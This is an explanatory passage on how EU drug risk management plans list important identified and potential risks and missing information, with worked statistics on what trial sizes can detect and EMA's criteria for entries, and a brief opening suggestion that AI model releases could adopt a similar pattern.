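# Declaring important potential risks and missing information in EU drug risk management plans, and whether AI model releases could be made to do the same

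## What a risk management plan is and what approval leaves unknown

A pharmaceutical company must file a risk management plan (RMP) when it applies to sell a medicine in the European Union. The plan lists the serious harms the medicine causes, the harms the company suspects but cannot confirm, and the uses and patient groups for which there is too little safety data. The company also commits to some action on each. Regulators assess the plan with the rest of the application, and the company keeps it up to date while the medicine is on sale. AI developers also release models before anyone has tested everything the models can do, and the plan is one pattern a regulator might borrow to make them list what they have not tested.

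Risk management plans exist because regulators approve medicines before they know everything about them. A company may sell a medicine in the EU only with a marketing authorisation, which the authorities grant only if they judge that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), the compromise text behind the EU's new medicines law, restates that rule in its first recital. The authorities judge benefits and risks for a specific indication, meaning the disease and the patients for which the company seeks approval. An approved medicine can therefore be quite dangerous if the disease is worse. For example, regulators may approve a cancer medicine that damages the bone marrow, but they would reject a headache tablet that did the same.

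Regulators have to judge a new medicine on the evidence available at the time. Its trials usually enrol hundreds or thousands of people, run for months or a few years, and leave out many of the patients who will later take it. Some harms surface only after approval. Waiting for more evidence would leave patients who need the medicine without it, and much of the missing evidence can come only from ordinary use. The EU therefore lets the medicine onto the market and requires the company to write down the open questions and pursue them.

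### Who writes, assesses and decides

The company writes the plan and pays for the work in it. Most innovative medicines, including all those with a new active substance for cancer, diabetes or HIV, take the central route to market, in which the company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) assesses the plan. National authorities nominate most of its members, who sit with independent experts and representatives of patients and health professionals. EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks and gives an opinion. The European Commission, not EMA, then makes the legal decision, which applies across the EU.

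Many generics and older medicines go through national authorities instead. Those authorities assess the plan themselves and grant the authorisation for their own countries.

Pharmacovigilance, the P in PRAC, is the work of detecting, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of medicines. EMA's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025), the introduction to the EU's official guidance on that work, lists preventing harm from authorised medicines as one of the law's two underlying aims. That aim covers use "within or outside the terms of marketing authorisation", so it applies even when a doctor prescribes a medicine for a disease that the regulators never considered.

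A company must file a risk management plan with every new application. If a medicine has no plan, the authorities may require one when the company applies for a significant change to the authorisation, according to EMA's *Risk management plans*. A national authority can also require a plan for a nationally authorised medicine whenever it is concerned about a risk affecting the medicine's benefit-risk balance.

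### The three kinds of safety concern

Every entry on the plan's list is a safety concern, and each belongs to one of three categories.

An important identified risk is a harmful clinical outcome that the medicine has been shown to cause and that is serious enough to affect its balance of benefit and risk. One example is stomach bleeding from anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which doctors consider when choosing a painkiller for an elderly patient. Most side effects don't meet this standard. If a tablet gives one patient in ten a mild headache, the company mentions the headache in the leaflet but doesn't list it as an important identified risk.

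An important potential risk is a harmful clinical outcome that a drug is suspected of causing, on scientific grounds but without enough evidence to confirm it. The outcome must also be one that would affect the drug's balance of benefit and risk if confirmed. Suppose a company develops a new painkiller from a chemical family in which other drugs have injured people's livers. In its trials, a few patients had raised liver readings, but none had liver failure. The company cannot fairly call liver injury an effect of the drug, but it cannot rule it out either, so it lists severe liver injury as an important potential risk.

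Missing information is a gap in knowledge about a drug's safety in an expected use or patient group, where there is reason to think that the safety profile could differ. Pregnancy is the most familiar case. Companies usually exclude pregnant women from trials, but many people with migraine are women of childbearing age, and some will take a new migraine tablet before they know they are pregnant. If the company has almost no data on pregnant women, it may list "use during pregnancy" as missing information.

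A potential risk specifies a harm, such as liver injury, so researchers can count cases of it. An entry for missing information, such as "use during pregnancy", specifies a situation but no particular harm, so researchers first have to find out what happens to those patients. That makes the question vaguer and the answer harder to recognise. The company and the regulators also have to agree which suspected risks and gaps are important enough to list, and the current criteria are narrower than the definitions alone might suggest.

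The categories have a basis in law as well as in guidance. Article 8(3) of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's basic law on medicines, requires a company's risk management to be proportionate to the identified risks, the potential risks and the need for more safety data after approval.

### The seven parts of the plan

The list of safety concerns takes up about a page of a document that can run to more than a hundred pages. The rest of the plan either leads up to the list or follows from it.

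| Part | Title | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| I | Product overview | The active substance, how it works, the indication and the dose |
| II | Safety specification | What is known and unknown about safety, ending in the list of safety concerns |
| III | Pharmacovigilance plan | How the company will monitor or study each safety concern |
| IV | Plans for post-authorisation efficacy studies | Studies of how well the medicine works, where the authorities have made them a condition of approval |
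| V | Risk minimisation measures | Warnings, patient cards and other steps to reduce harm, and how the company will check that they work |
| VI | Summary of the plan | A short account for the public |
| VII | Annexes | Study protocols, questionnaires for following up side effects, and other supporting papers |

Part II has eight modules, ordered to follow the reasoning the company has to go through. The first describes the disease and the people who have it, because a heart attack in a patient with diabetes may have nothing to do with the medicine. The next three cover the findings from laboratory and animal studies, the number and kind of people who took the medicine in trials, and the groups the trials left out. The fifth covers experience from any market where the medicine is already on sale, and the sixth covers additional EU requirements, chiefly the potential for illegal misuse. In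 the seventh, the company argues for or against treating each hazard as important, and the eighth lists the resulting safety concerns.

Once the new painkiller's maker has listed severe liver injury at the end of Part II, it must propose in Part III how to find out whether the suspicion is right, perhaps by using hospital records to compare liver injuries among people taking the new tablet and people taking an older one. In Part V it proposes how to protect patients in the meantime, for instance with a warning in the leaflet and advice to doctors to test liver function. When results arrive, the company returns to Part II and argues for moving the entry to another category, keeping it where it is or removing it.

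### How the duty came about

The three categories existed before the EU required companies to file a plan. In 2004 the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed common technical rules, adopted E2E, a guideline on planning pharmacovigilance. Under E2E a company writes a safety specification, which summarises important identified risks, important potential risks and important missing information, and then a pharmacovigilance plan based on it. The guideline did not cover steps to reduce the risks.

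The EU made this a legal requirement in November 2005, when a revision of its medicines law took effect. Applicants had to describe their risk management system "where appropriate". In practice that meant mainly medicines with a new active substance, and some other cases, such as a major new use of an old medicine. The EU also combined E2E's two documents with a part on risk minimisation, giving the plan roughly its current form.

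A second change in the law, adopted in 2010 after a long Commission review and applied since July 2012, removed the words "where appropriate". Every new application then had to include a plan, even for a generic copy of a medicine that doctors had prescribed for decades. The same legislation created PRAC and replaced the previous rulebook, Volume 9A, with the good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP), a set of modules that each cover one process. Module V covers risk management plans.

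Module V came into force on 2 July 2012, and EMA has revised it twice. Revision 1, of 25 April 2014, made mostly minor changes. It changed the requirements for the public summary in Part VI and aligned the definitions of "missing information" and "safety concern" with the legal texts. Revision 2, which EMA put out for consultation in February 2016 and published on 30 March 2017, changed the policy on which safety concerns belong in the plan, narrowing the criteria because the lists had grown long.

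### The law in December 2026

The current rules have three levels. At the top, Directive 2001/83/EC and Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 require the company to file a plan and give the authorities their powers. Below them, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012 sets the plan's content and format in Articles 30 to 33 and Annex I. The third level, Module V, is guidance and contains nearly all the detail that a company and its assessors rely on when they disagree about an entry.

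The Commission has recently amended the middle level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), most of which has applied since 12 February 2026, contains eighteen points of amendment, and none of them touches Articles 30 to 33 or Annex I. What a company must write in its plan is therefore the same as before. The changes bear on the plan only at its edges:

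- A company's master file, its own description of its pharmacovigilance system, must include the sites where staff prepare, carry out and maintain risk management plans.
- The periodic safety reports that companies send to regulators after approval must now include updates on how the risk minimisation measures are being put into practice, as well as the results of any checks on whether they work.
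- When an authority obliges a company to run an observational safety study, the company must enter the protocol in EMA's electronic register before it starts to collect data, and an abstract of the final report within a month of finishing it.

The last of these could matter more than its place in the text suggests. If a protocol has been in the register for years without a final report, readers can see that a question is still unanswered.

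The planned third revision of Module V is late. *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2025), an EMA official's slides for industry representatives from November 2025, scheduled a public consultation on the module for the second quarter of 2026. The slides listed Module V neither among the revisions required by the amended regulation nor among those following from new ICH guidelines, which fits with the plan's legal basis having stayed the same. In late August 2026, EMA's web page *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* still had no document under consultation, and its change log, which starts in February, recorded none. EMA appears not to have opened the consultation by early December either, so Revision 2 of 2017 remains in force. That revision took thirteen months from consultation to publication, and at the same pace the third is unlikely to be final before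 2028.

The European Parliament gave its final approval to a reform of the whole body of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. The EU published the reform, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649, on 3 December. Both enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes the two years between as a transition phase, in which member states change their national laws, the Commission adopts the detailed acts, and EMA and the national authorities write guidance and adapt their procedures. A company that files an application now still files its risk management plan under the old law.

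The reform is most likely to change the plans for generics. A generic has the same active substance as an earlier "reference" medicine, and nearly always the same safety concerns. Each generic company must currently file its own plan, though it may omit most of Part II and copy the reference medicine's list of safety concerns. The Commission's original proposal for the Directive, in April 2023, would have exempted makers of generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) from filing a plan if the reference medicine had no risk minimisation measures beyond the routine ones and its authorisation had not been withdrawn. Negotiators reworked much of the text over the next three years, so the conditions in the adopted Directive may differ.

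The argument for the exemption is that duplicate plans take time and give regulators no new information. The proposal's conditions address the obvious objections that patients taking a copy need the same special warnings as patients taking the original, and that someone has to remain responsible for the list. They do less to resolve the open questions, because a medicine can have several potential risks and items of missing information on its list without any special measures to reduce harm. Under the 2023 wording, only the original company would have to pursue those entries in a plan, often when cheaper copies were taking most of its sales.

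## Working out what the clinical trials could not show

Modules SII to SIV of the safety specification deal with the limits of the company's own evidence. Companies write them to EMA's template, *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* (2018). The *Guidance on the Early Access to Medicines Scheme (EAMS)* from the UK regulator, the MHRA, uses nearly the same forms for medicines that patients can get before approval.

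### Animal and laboratory findings (SII)

A company tests a new substance on cells and animals before giving it to people. In SII it summarises the significant findings on poisoning after single or repeated doses, harm to fertility or the foetus, damage to genes, cancer, and effects on the heart and nervous system. It also explains what each finding means for people.

Whether the company has to pursue the finding depends largely on that explanation. If high doses of the new painkiller cause tumours in the forestomach of rats, a part of the stomach that people do not have, the company can briefly explain why it thinks the tumours are irrelevant to patients and do nothing more about them. If the rats also had liver damage, the company could not dismiss it for the same reason and would probably have to propose severe liver injury as a risk. EMA also accepts that an animal study the company has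 not done may itself be missing information.

Results that show no harm belong in SII when they are relevant to the expected patients. If women of childbearing age will use the medicine, the company has to report its reproductive studies even if the animals and their young were unharmed. At approval, those results may be the only evidence about the medicine's effects in pregnancy.

### How many people, for how long (SIII)

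In SIII the company counts everyone who took the medicine across all its trials, and breaks the total down by length of treatment, age and sex, dose and, where it matters, ethnic origin. It gives the number of people and the person-time (ten people taking the medicine for a year make ten person-years). The age bands have to fit the patients, so a medicine for older people needs separate rows for those aged 65 to 74, 75 to 84, and 85 or over. EMA does not normally regard these totals as commercial secrets, so people who request the plan can see them.

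Person-time can be misleading without the table on length of treatment. If 1,200 people take a tablet for a month, they contribute 100 person-years, the same as 100 people who take it for a year. Only the year-long group could reveal a harm that takes six months to develop.

The dose table is also useful because companies often try higher doses than the one they finally sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts the patients who took those doses towards the safety evidence, according to *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), its guidance for companies planning trials. A harm that grows with the dose should show up more readily in those patients than in people taking the ordinary dose.

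### Who was not in the trials (SIV)

SIV starts with the exclusion criteria, the rules by which a company keeps certain patients out of a trial. It may want to protect them, or it may worry that their other illnesses will blur the results. The company goes through the important criteria in its pivotal trials, the ones on which the application mainly rests, and completes the same short form for each. If the painkiller's maker wanted to sell it to adults with arthritis, its entries might look like this:

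| Exclusion criterion | Reason for exclusion | Missing information? | Rationale, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney impairment | The kidneys clear the drug, so it could build up in the blood | Yes | |
| Daily use of blood thinners | Bleeding would be hard to trace to the tablet | Yes | |
| Pregnancy | Possible harm to the foetus | No | The leaflet will tell pregnant women not to take the tablet |
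| Age under 18 | No established dose for children | No | The company is applying for adults only |

The company has to give a reason only when it omits an excluded group from the list of missing information. But EMA accepts a group as missing information only if it falls within the drug's indication and other conditions are met.

Some patients are missing from trials even though no rule excluded them. In the 2014 version of its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, EMA pointed out that trial patients can differ from later users simply because the trial took place in hospitals rather than general practice. For example, a frail woman of 88 may meet every criterion but not enrol because she cannot get to a research hospital every fortnight.

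SIV therefore also has a table of the groups that are commonly scarce in trials. EMA supplies the rows:

- pregnant women and breastfeeding women
- patients with liver, kidney or heart impairment
- people with weakened immune systems
- patients whose disease is milder or more severe than the trials allowed
- people of relevant different ethnic origins
- carriers of relevant gene variants
- any other scarce group in which the company expects a different safety profile

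For each row, the company enters the number of people and their person-time, or states that the trials included none. It should specify the degree of impairment if it can, since mild and severe kidney disease may raise different worries. Children and older people are not on EMA's list of rows because the age table in SIII covers them.

The row for gene variants can matter a lot, as the case of the Alzheimer's medicine Leqembi (lecanemab) shows. EMA's medicines committee first recommended refusing it, partly because of ARIA, swelling and bleeding in the brain that doctors detect on scans. ARIA was most pronounced in people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4. EMA explained after the re-examination that the company had then proposed restricting the medicine to people with one copy or none, and had supplied new analyses without the 274 patients who had two. The medicine was approved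 on that basis. The company could propose this restriction only because it had enrolled people with two copies and knew their genes. If it had kept them out of the trials, it could have reported only that data on them were missing.

Between the exclusion forms and this table, the company inserts a statement, mostly written in advance by EMA, about harms that its trials could have missed in any patient. The statement describes the trials as "unlikely to detect certain types of adverse reactions", and the company chooses which types apply: rare reactions, reactions that appear long after treatment, or reactions to prolonged or cumulative exposure. A company that thinks its trials could detect more than this has to discuss what they could detect.

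Under the 2014 version, EMA expected companies to discuss these limits. They had to consider the number of patients, cumulative exposure (which might damage a particular organ) and long-term use (which might cause cancer). The ready-made statement saves time for both companies and assessors, but it is true of nearly every new medicine, so a company that tested 400 people can use the same words as one that tested 8,000. Readers who want to know how rare a side effect would have to be for the trials to miss it must work that out from the numbers in SIII.

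### How rare a harm the trials could miss

Suppose that a harm strikes a proportion *p* of the people who take a medicine, and that *n* people took it in the trials. Each person escapes the harm with probability 1 − *p*. If one person's outcome has no bearing on another's, all *n* people escape it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the company sees at least one case is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

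*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) gives realistic values for *n*. It uses EMA's public assessment reports on 200 new active substances approved between 2000 and 2010 to count everyone who had received at least one dose. The median was 1,708 people for ordinary medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. An earlier study found a median of 1,480 for successful UK applications from 1987 to 1989, so the numbers had grown only slightly in about two decades.

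Among 1,708 people, a harm that strikes one patient in 1,000 has about an 82% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.999^1,708). For a harm that strikes one in 10,000, the chance is about 16%.

The calculation also works backwards, for a harm that did not appear at all. The company cannot conclude that the medicine never causes it, but it can rule out high rates. By convention, it rules out any rate at which the trials would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no cases. The highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

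*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,708 people with no cases, the upper bound is 3/1,708, or about 1 in 570. Trials of that size could quite easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, and if half a million people then took the medicine, about 500 of them would suffer it.

The table applies both formulas to the two medians and to the minimums in international guidance, which are 300 people treated for six months and 100 treated for a year.

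| People who took the medicine | Chance of seeing a 1 in 100 harm | 1 in 1,000 harm | 1 in 10,000 harm | Upper bound if no cases appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,708 (median, ordinary medicines) | over 99.9% | 82% | 16% | 1 in 570 |
| 438 (median, orphan medicines) | 99% | 35% | 4% | 1 in 146 |
| 300 (minimum for six months) | 95% | 26% | 3% | 1 in 100 |
| 100 (minimum for a year) | 63% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 33 |

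The last two rows matter most for a medicine that patients will take for years. The minimums come from E1, a guideline from ICH, the international body that also wrote E2E. For long-term medicines against diseases that do not threaten life, E1 recommends that 1,000 to 1,500 people take the medicine in total, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year. ICH gave no reasons in the guideline for choosing 300 and 100. Duijnhoven and colleagues examined 84 long-term medicines and found that about 80% met the recommendations, on the generous assumption that companies had complied wherever the public report lacked the figure. For 49 of the 84, fewer than 1,000 people had taken the medicine for a year.

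Trials that only meet the minimum do not reveal much. If a harm takes a year to develop and then affects one patient in 50, a company that followed 100 people for a year has about a 13% chance of seeing no cases. Duijnhoven and colleagues thought the minimum was too low and suggested following 1,000 to 1,500 people long-term.

The main objections to much larger trials are delay and cost. A company would need to test a medicine on about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, and only 19 of the 200 medicines had been tested on more than 5,000. Patients would wait longer for every new medicine, including the safe ones. Duijnhoven and colleagues accepted that most people in the field would not tolerate the delay, and thought studies after approval might be a better way to assess long-term safety.

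FDA also varies the number of patients it expects from one medicine to another. It accepts fewer, and so more uncertainty, when a disease is life-threatening and has no satisfactory treatment. It may want more than 1,500 when the medicine brings only a small benefit, when healthy people will take it, when a safe and effective alternative is already on sale, or when animal studies or related drugs have raised concerns. SII therefore bears directly on SIII, since a bad result in animals can be a reason to test more people.

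### Why seeing a case is not enough

The formula gives only the chance that a case occurs among the trial patients. The chance that anyone can tell whether the medicine caused it depends on how often the same event happens without the medicine.

Aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, almost never happens spontaneously. In a trial of a few thousand people the expected number of cases is practically zero, so FDA would take one well-documented case with no other likely explanation as a warning, even without a comparison group. Severe liver injury is similar. For harms like these, the formula is a reasonable guide to what the trials could reveal.

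If a man of 70 has a heart attack during a trial of a prostate cancer drug, he might well have had it without the drug. The same problem arises when the harm resembles the disease being treated, such as asthma attacks in a trial of an asthma inhaler. To tell whether the drug is responsible, the company needs a comparison group, and the drug has to cause enough extra cases to stand out from those that would have happened anyway.

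Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, shows how many patients it can take to detect an increase in an event that also happens without the drug. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled its trials and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by a factor of 1.43, from a background of about 36 per 10,000 patients. In a trial programme of median size, with 1,708 people on the drug and 1,708 in the comparison group, the company should expect about nine heart attacks on the drug and about six in the comparison group. Chance alone often produces a difference of three. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a trial would need roughly 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing the increase at the usual level of significance. FDA restricted rosiglitazone partly because of the pooled analysis, and EU regulators suspended its authorisation.

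Duijnhoven and colleagues also worked out the numbers for other cases, again for an 80% chance of showing the effect:

| Rate of the harm without the medicine | Increase caused by the medicine | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Tenfold | 1,059 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Threefold | 7,832 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Twofold | 23,511 |
| 1 in 5,000 | Twofold | 117,697 |

A programme of median size could show the tenfold increase if it had a comparison group of similar size, but FDA notes that in many programmes almost all the long-term data come from studies without any comparison group. A modest increase in a common illness after a year or two of treatment is therefore about the hardest kind of harm to find before approval, and it may injure far more people than a rare reaction that doctors recognise at once.

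Six of the 200 medicines later lost their authorisation or had it suspended. Companies had tested those six on a median of 2,161 people, compared with 1,694 for the medicines still on sale. The difference was not statistically significant, and six medicines are too few to support any conclusion about trial size, but as a group these six did not have unusually small trials.

### Where the formula misleads

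The formula assumes that all *n* people were equally able to show the harm and that the rate in trials is the same as the rate among later users. Often neither is true, and the errors usually make the trials look more informative than they were.

Excluding patients from trials causes the worst error. Suppose that a harm affects one in 100 patients with severe kidney disease and nobody else, and that one in ten later users has severe kidney disease. Across all users the rate is 1 in 1,000, so the formula gives a trial programme of median size an 82% chance of detecting the harm. If the company kept patients with severe kidney disease out of its trials, the real chance is zero, and enrolling more patients without the disease would not raise it.

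Trials can also miss a risk without excluding the people it affects. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause severe skin reactions, and people who carry a gene variant called HLA-B\*1502 are far more likely to have them. According to the EMA's 2014 guideline, about 10% of people in some Asian populations carry the variant, but hardly anyone of European descent does. A company that ran its trials only in Europe could enrol 30,000 people and learn almost nothing about this risk.

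FDA advises companies to exclude patients only when there is an obvious reason to, and to make sure that their late-stage trials, taken together, include plenty of people from less restricted groups. This can raise the total number of such patients and still leave few in any single group. If 60 of the painkiller's trial patients had moderate kidney impairment and none of them had a serious bleed, the rate in that group could still be as high as 1 in 20 by the rule of three. The figure of 1 in 570 for the whole programme would not rule that out.

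The figure of 1,708 people may also be too large for the harm in question. Duijnhoven and colleagues counted healthy volunteers and anyone who took even one dose, but liver injury and blood disorders rarely follow a single dose. For long-term medicines, the FDA therefore recommends counting only people from studies with repeated doses. If 400 of the 1,708 were volunteers who took a single dose, 1,308 remain, and the upper bound on the risk rises from 1 in 570 to 1 in 436.

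Even when a harm occurs during a trial, someone has to notice it. Patients may not mention a loss of sexual function or a slight dulling of memory unless a doctor asks, and FDA warns that routine monitoring can miss such effects. It suggests questionnaires aimed at the suspected problem. Even a serious case may be attributed to chance if it is the only one. Among 1,708 people, the chance of seeing at least two cases of a harm that affects one in 1,000 is about 51%.

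Each calculation also concerns a single harm, and a medicine may have many. If a medicine caused 20 different harms, each in one patient in 1,000, a company with 1,708 trial patients should expect to see no cases of three or four of them. This is a reason to be wary of clean results, even when the trials had a good chance of showing at least one case of any particular harm.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company can sometimes detect a danger before anyone comes to harm. Statins, the cholesterol drugs, can in rare cases cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can be fatal. The FDA expects companies developing a new statin to measure creatine phosphokinase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged muscle. Raised levels in a few hundred patients can be a warning of rhabdomyolysis even if none of them develops it. The raised liver readings in the painkiller's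 trials were a similar warning.

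## Deciding which suspected risks and knowledge gaps go on the list

Modules SII to SIV give a company possible entries for the list, such as animal findings, unusual blood test results, and groups of patients who were missing from the trials. In module SVII, the company decides which of them to include, using the same template as for the earlier modules, EMA's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan in the EU* (2018). EMA tells companies not to copy the side effects from the product information, because only important risks belong on the list.

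EMA does not present the decision as a series of questions, but its definitions and examples amount to one. For a suspected harm, the company has to ask:

1. Is it a clinical outcome, meaning something that happens to a patient, as opposed to a test result?
2. Is there scientific evidence for suspecting the medicine?
3. Would the balance of benefit and risk change if the suspicion proved right?

For a gap in knowledge, it has to ask:

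1. Will people use the medicine in this way within the approved indication?
2. Is there a scientific reason to expect that its safety would be different?
3. Have too few such patients taken it for anyone to tell?

If the answer to any question is no, the company can normally leave the entry off.

### Testing a suspected harm

Many trial findings are test results. EMA wants the company to name the harm that an abnormal result could lead to, such as bleeding rather than a low platelet count, or serious infection rather than neutropenia (a shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria). The painkiller's maker should list severe liver injury and mention the raised liver readings as evidence for it. The harm is an identified risk if the abnormality has already led to it in patients, but it can be listed as a potential risk even if only the test results have changed. Serious infections,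 for example, can be an important potential risk before there is enough clinical evidence linking them to the neutropenia.

The company also needs grounds for its suspicion. EMA asks for more than theoretical considerations and accepts several kinds of support:

- a signal (a hint, often from side-effect reports, that a medicine may cause something) that an investigation has neither confirmed nor refuted
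- a harm that related medicines cause and that this one could plausibly share
- a harm in animal or laboratory studies that has not appeared in people
- a harm in trials or population studies with too few cases to interpret, or with an unexpected rate in the comparison group

EMA's examples are less strict than that rule. A company should consider listing new cancers if the way the medicine works makes them plausible and the trials were too short or too small to settle the matter. It should list abuse if the medicine's properties make abuse possible and this could lead to addiction or a fatal overdose, even if nobody has abused it yet. An argument from mechanism is enough in both cases, but EMA does not explain how such an argument differs from a theoretical consideration, so a company and its assessors could reasonably disagree about the same entry.

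To judge how a suspected risk would affect the balance of benefit and risk, the company supposes that good studies have confirmed it. The company then asks whether the harm would be an important identified risk, given its seriousness, frequency and severity. Harms that can kill, disable or cause birth defects usually qualify unless doctors can reliably prevent or manage them. Common reactions severe enough to make patients stop treatment also usually qualify, as do frequent, severe reactions such as depression, which can ruin quality of life and may lead to suicide.

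The test is hard to apply to a suspected harm because nobody knows how often the harm occurs. If the painkiller destroyed the liver of one patient in 500, regulators would probably take it off the market, but at one in a million it might be safer than the painkillers people already take. EMA does not tell the company which rate to assume. The highest rate that the trials have not ruled out seems a reasonable choice.

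The 2016 draft of Revision 2 had a more practical test. A potential risk was important if confirming it would lead doctors to lower the dose or monitor some patients more often, and usually unimportant if monitoring would stay the same. EMA deleted this test after the consultation. Companies now argue about the overall balance of benefits and risks, which is closer to what regulators decide at approval but harder for an outsider to check.

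One of EMA's examples involves all three questions. Some medicines lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, measured on an electrocardiogram. The longer interval does no damage by itself, but it can trigger torsade de pointes, a fast, irregular heartbeat that can be fatal. In the example, a related medicine lengthens the interval, and the new medicine either caused no torsade in its trials or lengthened the interval by less than the amount that usually causes torsade. EMA classes torsade as an important potential risk of the new medicine.

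The company names torsade as the risk because the longer QT interval is only a measurement. The evidence comes from the related medicine, and a potentially fatal harm would weigh heavily against most medicines. The absence of torsade from the company's trials proves little, because torsade is rare even with medicines that cause it.

Tumours in a rat's forestomach would not be enough evidence to list cancer as a potential risk, because people have no forestomach. If a harm is more common on the medicine than on placebo in a well-designed randomised trial, EMA generally considers the evidence strong enough to treat it as an identified risk instead of a potential one.

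### Why "off-label use" is too vague an entry

Doctors sometimes prescribe a medicine off-label, meaning outside the terms of its authorisation, for example to a child when the company applied for adults only. If this is likely and would cause a specific safety problem, EMA expects the company to list that problem. It prefers an entry such as "severe bleeding [in off-label paediatric use]" to "off-label use in children". If bleeding is already on the list as a risk for adults, the company does not need a separate entry.

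"Off-label use in children" describes what doctors do without identifying a harm. A company could count prescriptions for years and learn only that doctors prescribe the medicine to children. The consultancy NDA Group made a similar point in EMA's *Comments received from public consultation on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017), a collection of responses to the 2016 draft, arguing that confirming off-label use reveals nothing about the balance of benefit and risk unless patients come to harm. If the entry is instead severe bleeding, the company knows which hospital records to look for.

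EMA has the same objection to "medication error". The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim asked whether the plan for an insulin product should list low or high blood sugar caused by medication errors, instead of just "medication errors". EMA's examples suggest that it should.

Naming specific harms is not always helpful, though. BfArM, one of Germany's medicines regulators, pointed out that a single drug interaction can cause many harms, especially if one drug interferes with how the body breaks down another. Doctors would try to prevent the interaction itself, so listing each possible harm would not help them much. BfArM preferred entries such as increased overall toxicity when combined with a certain type of drug, and it wanted companies to be able to list medication errors as separate concerns. EMA left some room for such entries by asking for the particular harm "when possible".

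A company may still have responsibilities toward children when its medicine is approved only for adults. In another of EMA's examples, a medicine has worked only in adults, but children with the disease have no safe and effective treatment, and doctors are likely to try it on them. The company should then consider listing the specific harm as an important potential risk, and a safety study in children may be appropriate.

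### Testing a gap in knowledge

To decide whether a knowledge gap belongs on the list, the company starts with the approved indication and the leaflet. If the leaflet tells a group of patients not to take the medicine, the lack of data on them does not count as missing information. The painkiller's maker could therefore leave pregnancy off its list, while the maker of the migraine tablet could list it if its leaflet did not tell pregnant women to avoid the tablet.

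In EMA's main example, a company excluded patients with severe kidney impairment from its trials, but the medicine is not contraindicated for them. What the company knows about how the body absorbs and clears the medicine suggests that it may behave differently in these patients. The company should therefore list "use in patients with renal impairment" as missing information.

The same exclusion can lead to no entry for another medicine. BfArM gave the example of a drug that the liver does not help break down. If its trials left out patients with liver disease, the missing data is unlikely to matter.

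EMA does not specify how many patients are enough to close a knowledge gap. The painkiller's 60 trial patients with moderate kidney impairment would hardly be enough, because their results do not rule out a fairly high rate of serious bleeding.

Another example is a medicine that regulators approve first for adults and later for children with the same disease. They base the second approval on a small study in children and the assumption that the adult results carry over. EMA says there are no specific safety concerns in children compared with adults. But nobody has studied long-term safety in children, so the company may list "long term safety in children" as missing information and should consider a post-authorisation safety study (PASS).

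Under the template, a company may list a gap if there is a scientific rationale for expecting a different safety profile, or if "further data collection is warranted of another reason". The example about children does not meet the first ground, so EMA can include it only under the second, which is much looser. EMA does not say what the other reasons are. For children, one plausible reason is that regulators approved the medicine largely on evidence from adults, and children may take it for many years while they are still growing.

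### Hearing damage: one worry, two entries

Sometimes a suspected harm and a knowledge gap arise from the same facts. Suppose related medicines have damaged people's hearing after long use, and hardly anyone has taken the new medicine for more than a few months. EMA tells the company to list ototoxicity (damage to the ear) as a potential risk and long-term use as missing information.

The company has to study the two entries differently. To investigate ototoxicity, it has to test people's hearing. If it listed only long-term use, it might follow patients for five years and rely on them to report side effects, and many would blame slow hearing loss on age. It might also miss kidney damage if it listed only ototoxicity and spent the five years testing patients' hearing. The company may be able to close one entry before the other, because good studies could show that the medicine does not harm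 hearing while other effects of long-term use are still unknown.

EMA calls "long-term use" too unspecific for a potential risk. The term is acceptable here because it describes the knowledge gap, while ototoxicity describes the harm.

The line between important potential risks and missing information is not always clear. Boehringer complained that the 2016 draft put a "justified supposition" of harm in an unstudied group under potential risks, but put an "expected" difference in safety under missing information. EMA changed the wording, but both categories still require a scientific reason. NDA Group suggested classifying an entry as a potential risk if the company anticipates a specific harm.

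This rule leaves fairly little room for missing information. The company must have some reason to expect a difference but be unable to say what the harm would be. Severe kidney impairment fits, because it can make a medicine build up in the blood, which could worsen almost any of its side effects. If the company has no idea what might happen in a group of patients, it has no reason to give, unless it can rely on the looser ground.

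### Explaining what was left off

In section SVII.1.1, EMA requires the company to list the identified and potential risks that it judged unimportant and to say why. The template gives four reasons and a space for others. The examples below come from various places in the template, and each is matched to the reason that fits it best.

| Accepted reason | Example that fits |
|---|---|
| The effect on patients is minimal, given how severe their disease is | Reversible hair loss from a medicine for a life-threatening cancer |
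| The harm is serious but infrequent, and acceptable given the disease | Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction, at a rate that leaves the medicine's balance positive |
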